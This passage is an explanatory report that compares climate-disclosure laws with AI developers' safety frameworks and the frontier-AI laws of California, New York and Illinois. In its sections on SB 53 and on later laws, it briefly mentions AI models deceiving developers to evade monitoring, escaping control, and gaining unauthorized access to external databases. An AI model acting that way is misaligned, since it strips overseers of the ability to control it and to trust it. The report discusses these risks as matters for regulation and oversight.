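The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 261* (2023) has a lower revenue threshold of $500 million. It requires companies to publish a report on their own websites every two years about the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing to reduce or adapt to them. The act covers only financially material risks. Insurers are exempt; their state regulators had already adopted a reporting standard based on the TCFD in 2022.

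SB 261 refers companies to the TCFD recommendations of June 2017 or any successor to them. A company can also use the ISSB standards, whether voluntarily or because another government requires them. The legislature thus turned a voluntary template into law by reference instead of writing its own list of disclosures.

California's law also kept some of the template's flexibility. A company that cannot make all the recommended disclosures must make them "to the best of its ability", explain any gaps in detail and describe how it will fill them. This resembles the British "comply or explain" rule, except that the British rule lets a company choose not to make a disclosure even if it could.

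The act does not require companies to have these reports assured, but the state must hire a nonprofit organization to review some of them every two years and identify the inadequate ones. The state can fine a company up to $50,000 a year for publishing an inadequate report or none at all. This maximum is a tenth of the one under SB 253, and 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold.

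The table compares the three laws as first enacted.

| | CSRD | SB 253 | SB 261 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Large companies, listed or private; smaller listed companies except the smallest; foreign groups with over €150 million of EU turnover and a sizeable subsidiary or branch there | US companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in California | US companies with over $500 million in revenue that do business in California, except insurers |
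| What they report | Material risks to the company and its material effects on people and the environment, under the ESRS | Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, under the GHG Protocol | Climate-related financial risks and the company's response, under the TCFD recommendations or the ISSB standards |
| When | Every year, starting in stages with the 2024 to 2028 financial years | Every year, from 2026 for Scope 1 and 2 and from 2027 for Scope 3 | Every two years, from 1 January 2026 |
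| Outside check | Limited assurance from the first report | Limited assurance for Scope 1 and 2 from 2026, reasonable from 2030; limited assurance for Scope 3 from 2030 | None before publication; a state contractor reviews some reports |
| Penalty | Set by each member state | Up to $500,000 a year | Up to $50,000 a year |

### Measured quantities and a company's own judgement

The most important difference between the two Californian laws is that SB 253 requires companies to report how much they emitted in the previous year, while SB 261 requires reports on how climate change might affect a company's business in the future.

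SB 253 would require the power company from the earlier example to report its gas plant's emissions, and a verifier could check the figure against the amount of gas the plant bought. SB 261 would require the company to consider how a carbon price might affect the plant's profit, and the answer would depend on the price it assumed. No record could show which price is right. A regulator could criticize the company for ignoring carbon prices, but would struggle to prove that it should have assumed a higher price.

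Some disclosures fall between the two. When a supermarket chain multiplies the amount of milk it buys by an industry average for emissions, the result looks like a measurement but is an estimate of what other businesses emitted. And an SB 261 report contains some plain facts, such as whether the board has a climate committee. The federal appeals court that reviewed both laws drew a similar distinction in November 2026. It left the Scope 1 and 2 requirements in force but found that Scope 3 reporting and SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

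AI safety frameworks also combine the two kinds of statement. A developer can calculate how much computing power it used to train a model, but even after extensive tests, it must rely partly on judgement to decide whether the model could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon.

### How California's first deadline moved to November 2026

The legislature left the practical details to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air quality regulator. SB 253 originally gave CARB until 1 January 2025 to adopt a regulation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 219* (2024) amended both climate laws. The amended text of SB 253, the California Legislature's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (2025), sets a later deadline of 1 July 2025, lets a parent company file one report for its whole group, and lets CARB decide when in the year Scope 3 reports are due.

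CARB missed the later date too. Companies' first reporting year was approaching, but no regulation yet specified when in that year they had to report or in what form. In December 2024, CARB announced that it would be lenient about the first reports and accept whatever emissions data companies already had or were collecting.

CARB adopted a regulation on 26 February 2026 that set a first reporting deadline of 10 August, according to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*. The regulation still needed approval from the Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state agencies' rules. On 24 June, less than seven weeks before the deadline, CARB withdrew the regulation to make changes and moved the deadline to 10 November. Sidley's *SB 253 Update* (2026) explains that the extra three months were meant to give companies time to report after the regulation became final.

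Companies had 29 days' notice. The Office of Administrative Law approved the regulation on 12 October, more than 15 months after the amended deadline for adopting it, and it took effect the same day, according to Legal 500's *SB 253 Is Official* (2026). The short notice probably mattered little, because CARB had published its guidance in September and was asking companies only for data they already had.

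The appeals court suspended SB 261 on 18 November 2025, about six weeks before the first reports were due, and CARB announced on 1 December that it would not enforce the deadline while the case continued. Some companies published risk reports anyway. G&A Institute's *G&A/ Ceres Research* describes a study of these first voluntary reports that the institute carried out with Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on sustainability.

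### The first reports under SB 253

About 2,500 companies came under the November deadline, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). Companies had to work out for themselves whether the law applied. In October, CARB sent what it called a "courtesy" letter to those that might qualify, according to Crowell & Moring's *CA SB 253* (2026). The appeals court ruled one day before the deadline and left the deadline unchanged.

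In the first round of reporting, the regulator, CARB, required much less than the act does. Its guidance, *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), allowed companies to send an existing annual report, reuse figures they had given to another program, or fill in a template. CARB accepted figures without assurance, although the act requires limited assurance from 2026. A company that was not collecting emissions data in December 2024, and had no plans to, could instead send a letter on its letterhead saying so.

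An exemption for companies without data could encourage companies to stop measuring. The regulator, CARB, avoided this by limiting the exemption to companies that were not already collecting data when it was announced. But the exemption still makes the first round a weaker test of mandatory reporting, because only companies that already measured their emissions had to report them. The law could have changed the companies that had never measured their emissions the most, and they could wait another year.

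People who hope to learn about AI companies' emissions may be disappointed. Marketplace names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies covered and notes that neither had published a carbon report before. If either company was not collecting or planning to collect the data in December 2024, it could have sent a letter instead of a report. Even a full report might omit emissions from computing power that an AI developer rents in another company's data center. The emissions from that electricity generally count as Scope 2 for the data center operator and Scope 3 for the developer. The developer did not have to report Scope 3 in 2026 and, after the court's ruling, may never have to.

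Eric Masanet, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who is trying to estimate AI's emissions, told Marketplace that hardly any technology company's sustainability report has a separate line for AI. SB 253 doesn't require one, so a company that runs AI models and streams films from the same buildings can report a single total for both.

Companies also had some freedom in how they calculated Scope 2 emissions. A company normally multiplies the electricity it buys by an emission factor, which is the average carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity. A data center that uses 1 million megawatt-hours a year would report 350,000 tonnes with a factor of 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour, but 300,000 tonnes with a factor of 0.30. The US Environmental Protection Agency had not released its latest factors on its usual schedule, so CARB let companies use the agency's 2023 figures,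 a 2024 set that an outside group had produced with the agency's public code, or another credible source. CARB encouraged companies to name their source but did not require them to.

CARB has not yet published a count of the filings. According to Legal 500, its staff aim to post the results within 90 days of the deadline (by 8 February 2027) and to make both the reports and the letters public. The letters may be the most informative part of the first round, since they will show which of the largest companies in the United States were not measuring their emissions at the end of 2024. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026) advises companies that missed the deadline to file anyway, because they could face a fine.

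The leniency applies only to 2026. CARB is writing a second regulation for 2027 onward, which will cover accounting methods, assurance and report format. Unless CARB extends the exemption, companies that sent a letter in November will then have to measure their emissions for the first time.

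## Voluntary AI safety frameworks before the laws

Unlike climate disclosure, which began with one template for every company, AI safety frameworks began when a single company wrote rules for itself. Other developers then wrote their own versions.

### Anthropic's framework as an example

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers four dangers. AI could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, or help well-funded teams develop new ones. It could also sabotage the organizations that rely on it, and it could take over or greatly speed up research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for AI research, so that threshold is a good one to follow through the document.

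Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

Under the policy, progress is "twice as fast" when one year brings about the same gain as two normal years. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed therefore takes a gain of about 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. An 18-fold gain would mean progress only about 1.3 times as fast as normal. The speed also has to be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and the trend has to look likely to accelerate further.

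The policy doesn't specify a test for whether a model or the company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show this, so its staff weigh whatever evidence they have. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's filings, shows how close the result can be. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

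On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, which the policy allows. A day earlier, it had written in the technical report on its newest model that the model itself probably did not meet the threshold. It makes sense to count forecasts because by the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

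The statement appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Without the listing, the public might have had to wait for the next Risk Report, a safety assessment that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The news therefore came first from a financial disclosure, although the framework is meant for this purpose.

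Meeting the threshold triggers safeguards that Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do. It will keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from insiders, whether people or AI systems. It will also fund ambitious security research, test its models systematically for dangerous behavior, and get at least one outside expert to review its Risk Reports. Anthropic's own testers must also become better at finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

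Anthropic had reached a version of that last goal by the time it met the threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October 2026 as the completion date, almost three months ahead of schedule. The company had built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of outside participants who attacked Anthropic's biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic also set the goal and judged the result itself.

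The policy also lists more demanding safeguards for the whole industry. Under these, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a major government could not do significantly more catastrophic harm by using or stealing its model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these safeguards on its own.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The decision needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk its competitors already create.

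The same two people must propose any change to the policy, and the board votes on it in consultation with the trust. Anthropic needs no outside approval, but it must publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

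| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
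| A process for updating the framework | 12 |

Six companies, or half of those with frameworks, had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. A far smaller share of companies made all eleven TCFD disclosures. But METR began its list in August 2024 by describing what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, so those three were almost certain to score well. If all three had left out something important, METR's list would probably omit it too. The TCFD, by contrast, first decided what investors needed and then checked whether companies provided it.

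The count also shows only whether an element is present. In its framework, Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Elon Musk's company xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware and illegal discrimination, which are real harms but far less severe than the catastrophes most other frameworks address.

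### How the frameworks spread

In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalls hoping that the first version would start what it called a race to the top. Companies would compete to have stronger safeguards, and governments would later turn the companies' policies into law. By May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks.

All three were among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul that month. The deadline for publishing a framework was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

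METR listed twelve frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none ten months after the summit in France. More than eight may have missed the deadline, since some of the twelve could have published late. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, much like declarations of support for the TCFD.

The twelve companies include several of the best-known developers, so the frameworks cover more of the most advanced work than one would expect from so few companies. However, the list includes no Chinese developers. That matters for the argument over pausing, which depends on what a careful company's competitors will do.

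### How Anthropic revised its early rules

In October 2024, a year after its first policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept its own rules. Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses on its page of policy updates:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
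- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for publishing them. The second version of its framework, issued at the same time, relaxed some of the rules it had broken. The company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and it dropped the exact safety margin because nobody could yet measure one reliably. It also stopped naming the tests in advance. The test schedule and the margin may both have been poor rules, but Anthropic decided that itself after breaking them.

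Anthropic made a narrower change in May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It had designed these mainly for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons. The security safeguards originally covered theft by most insiders, but version 2.2 excluded employees with sophisticated skills and those working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to jailbreak a model than to steal it, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. This is plausible, but Anthropic lowered the standard just as it had to meet it.

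### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

The earlier versions centred on what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research center GovAI, explains that in practice Anthropic had to pause if a model was about to reach the next level of capability before adequate protections were ready.

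Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and gives three main reasons. First, it had become hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such trials finished.

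The second reason was politics. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger as models improved and would coordinate stronger protections, but governments prioritized competitiveness and growth instead.

Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

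All three reasons contribute to an argument about competition. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong safety case or believes it has lost its significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

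A close race in which at least one competitor is careless falls between these cases. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in such a race, though it says it would strongly consider a pause. This may well be the usual situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

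A pledge to pause matters most when it is hardest to keep. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and it withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels at which pausing would have been hardest. It could instead have kept the wording and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would never need to stop, but it considered that option and rejected it as contrary to the policy's purpose. Because Anthropic made the change openly, outsiders can at least see what it no longer promises.

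Some critics object to the strategy behind the policy more than to any one version of it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calls the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". If that is right, copying it achieves little, while Anthropic's effort to stay ahead makes everyone move faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that a leading company also has more power to improve its competitors' practices, partly because the companies want to hire the same people.

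Anthropic later paused some of its work, which complicates the view that it had given up on pausing. On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after it reported meeting the research threshold, it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

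Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent that day, so the delay does not seem to have alarmed investors, though one day's trading is weak evidence. Management chose to pause, and the company decided both what would justify a pause and what would end it. Under the old pledge, outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had met its stated conditions for continuing.

In the same essay, Amodei called for a law to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. This is close to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, but the law would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

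### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's December 2025 comparison includes version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Both frameworks include conditions for halting release and development.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model can help a novice make a known threat, while a Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI has to protect a High model against theft during development and add safeguards before releasing it. For a Critical model, it needs safeguards against the risk itself during development, even if it never intends to release the model. This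 last rule covers harm that a company's own staff or systems could cause with an unreleased model.

Google DeepMind identifies ways a model might cause severe harm, then works out the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause each harm. It calls each set a Critical Capability Level. The levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The misuse category includes harmful manipulation of people, which OpenAI's three areas leave out.

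### Company rules and a common template

The TCFD gave every company the same list of eleven disclosures, and no company could remove one. AI developers have had no equivalent list. METR's *Published company policies* offers example frameworks that a developer could adapt, but METR calls them illustrative and does not recommend them. The Seoul commitments came closest because many companies agreed to them, but each signatory wrote its own thresholds and rules for changing them.

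Readers could check a company's disclosure against the TCFD list to see what it had left out. AI developers write their own frameworks, so when one removes a promise, the new version may still look complete, and readers have to compare it with the old one to notice. Anthropic makes this comparison easier by publishing its past versions and a list of changes.

Revisions are more serious for AI frameworks than for climate disclosures because a developer's framework, unlike a TCFD report, can include a promise to hold back a dangerous product. Revising the framework can therefore change what the company is prepared to do as well as what it reports.

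Company-written rules have the advantage of speed. The FSB's task force took a year and a half to produce a final template, while Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years. Some of those revisions addressed problems that nobody could have foreseen in 2023, such as how to define a doubling of AI progress. A fixed template from that year would probably contain tests that every leading model now passes. But a law that holds a developer to its own framework also has to control how the developer changes that framework. Otherwise, the developer could avoid a breach by rewriting the rule first.

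## How California, New York and Illinois wrote safety frameworks into law

California's SB 53 lets a developer change its safety framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and gives a reason. The act adds a penalty for breaking a rule that is still in the framework. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same structure.

### Which developers and dangers SB 53 covers

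California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two categories of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a company with billions in sales cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

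A start-up with $200 million of revenue that trains such a model has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each model it releases, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the Attorney General could not use them against a start-up that failed to report an incident.

The 10^26 threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110, an earlier federal order with its own reporting rules, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Critics of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, feared that a fixed threshold would go out of date, covering routine models while missing smaller ones that developers had trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend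 updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

A developer's documents have to deal with catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

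- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition serves the same purpose as materiality in climate reporting, but it leaves companies less choice. An AI developer cannot leave biological weapons out of its framework on the grounds that they seem unimportant to its business, whereas the tannery in the earlier example could leave out its chromium by rating it a minor matter. The developer does still judge whether its own model poses a foreseeable risk. The definition also excludes many harms. If a model helped fraudsters take $10 million from pensioners, for example, the loss would be far below the threshold.

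### What a large developer has to publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. Many of these topics were already common in voluntary frameworks, as a comparison with METR's December 2025 count shows.

| What the framework must describe under SB 53 | Closest element in METR's count, out of 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | None |
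| Capability thresholds, and how the developer tests for them | Capability thresholds: 9 |
| Safeguards that follow from the test results | Safeguards against misuse: 12 |
| Review of tests and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Conditions for halting release: 9 |
| Use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards | Internal or outside oversight: 12 |
| When and how the developer updates the framework | A process for updating: 12 |
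| Security for unreleased model weights | Security for model weights: 11 |
| How the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | None |
| Internal governance | Internal or outside oversight: 12 |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight | None |

"None" means only that METR did not count the element. OpenAI's framework, for example, already required safeguards for the most dangerous models, even if the company never released those models.

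The fourth row leaves out a large difference between SB 53 and the voluntary frameworks. The legislature made the procedures in the best voluntary frameworks compulsory, but it omitted their strongest promise, which was to halt release and development under certain conditions. Most of the voluntary frameworks contained such conditions. Under SB 53, a developer has to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it does not have to name any result that would make it hold the model back.

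Under SB 53, the developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires publication by the day a change takes effect. No official has to approve the change, so California had no power to refuse when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, less than two months after SB 53 came into force. The act only required the company to publish its reasons, which Anthropic did at length.

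Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially changed model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else they did to follow their frameworks. Developers already published much of this in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and they can use a system card under the act instead of a separate report.

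When developers redact trade secrets or security-sensitive details, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the act doesn't give any official the right to inspect that text on request.

### What the state receives in confidence

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and no transparency report is due in that time. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. No voluntary framework could have created this duty, because the duty requires a public body to receive the summaries.

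The duty to report critical safety incidents is also new. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

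The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Deception is the only item on the list that a developer has to report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign state copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until somebody was hurt. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), notes that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. If nobody was injured and the damage was modest, such a break-in would probably be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer. The report says California still has work to do, including getting enough information about serious incidents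 to the government.

The public will see little of this material. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals once a year. Because there are so few large developers, the office may have to keep even those totals vague to avoid identifying any of them.

### How a company's own rule becomes binding

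Each large developer, rather than the legislature, decides how dangerous a model may be and which safeguards it needs. The state can then seek a penalty if the developer does not follow what it wrote. Lawmakers therefore don't have to write technical rules that might be out of date within a year, and companies with different products can use different safeguards.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that if tests show a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, it will use a filter to block such requests in every product that offers the model. Its next model reaches that threshold. The company puts the filter in its chat app. It leaves the filter out of the direct access it sells to other businesses because the filter slows responses, but nobody misuses the model.

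The developer has still failed to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million without showing that anyone was harmed. If the company also wrote in its transparency report that every product had the filter, it may have made a materially false statement about its compliance, which carries a separate penalty of up to $1 million. It could defend itself against that second claim by showing that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, perhaps because an engineer had wrongly reported that the filter was on. The act has no good-faith exception for the missing filter.

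A competitor whose framework never mentioned a filter could release an equally capable model without one and break no promise, so the company with the more careful framework would be the one taken to court.

The first developer could also have removed the promise before the release. It would then have had 30 days to publish the change, so its customers might have spent a month relying on a promise it had already dropped. A court might have to decide which version applied during that month, and whether leaving the old version on the website was itself misleading.

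Enforcement depends on someone noticing a violation. An outside researcher who bought direct access could find the missing filter, but only people inside the company can see other broken promises, such as a skipped internal review. SB 53 therefore protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager.

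If the company fires a safety engineer who reported the missing filter and she sues, she has to show that her report was more likely than not a factor in the firing. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. A salesperson who noticed the same missing filter would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

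The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and less than half an hour's revenue for one with $20 billion a year. The act leaves unclear whether a court could count each day or each customer as a separate violation, which could raise the total. For a large developer, a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

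### What earlier bills would have required

SB 1047 went further than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The Carnegie Endowment describes the bills that followed as focusing more on transparency and less on liability. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes Newsom's veto to concerns that SB 1047 was too broad and not properly based on risk.

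After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts, whose work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and the new bill, SB 53, cites the report in its findings. A draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General write regulations under the act, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations each year.

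New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, lost more. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. That version replaced the entire original text before any of it had taken effect.

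The first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to write safety protocols specific enough for a reader to readily determine whether they had followed them, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended act has no such clause. The first version also required a yearly independent audit and let state officials see the unredacted protocols, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. It covered events that merely increased the risk of a disaster, as well as some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a more powerful one. Under the amended definition, such a model probably counts only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

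MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final act has no whistleblower protections and lower fines than the original proposal. Assembly member Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, still called it the strongest AI transparency law in the country, in a statement carried by EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. His claim was defensible at the time on incident deadlines and the regulator's powers, though Illinois matched the deadline seven months later.

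### New York and Illinois compared with California

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, ten framework topics and four kinds of incident. The table shows the main differences, based on the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

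| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
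| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year, with a fee |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Power for an agency to add reporting duties | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
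| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The 72-hour clock also starts earlier than California's 15-day one. In New York and Illinois, it starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company cannot wait for its investigation to finish. If engineers had good evidence on a Monday morning that a model had deceived its monitors, the company would have to report it to both states by Thursday morning. The report would not be due in California until 15 days after that Monday, or later if the company did not count the evidence as a discovery.

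New York's registration rules require a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, and the state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. The state has opened its registration portal, and on 17 November 2026 its Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul is also considering a requirement for emergency shut-off mechanisms. That would revive one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047.

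The late start for frameworks in Illinois matters less because the same companies already have to publish them for California. In a small addition that could help researchers, Illinois requires developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, so that software can compare results across models.

Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms caused by their models if they had published a safety protocol and transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. SB 315 gives no such protection and leaves developers' other legal duties unchanged.

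### Whether binding frameworks will become vaguer

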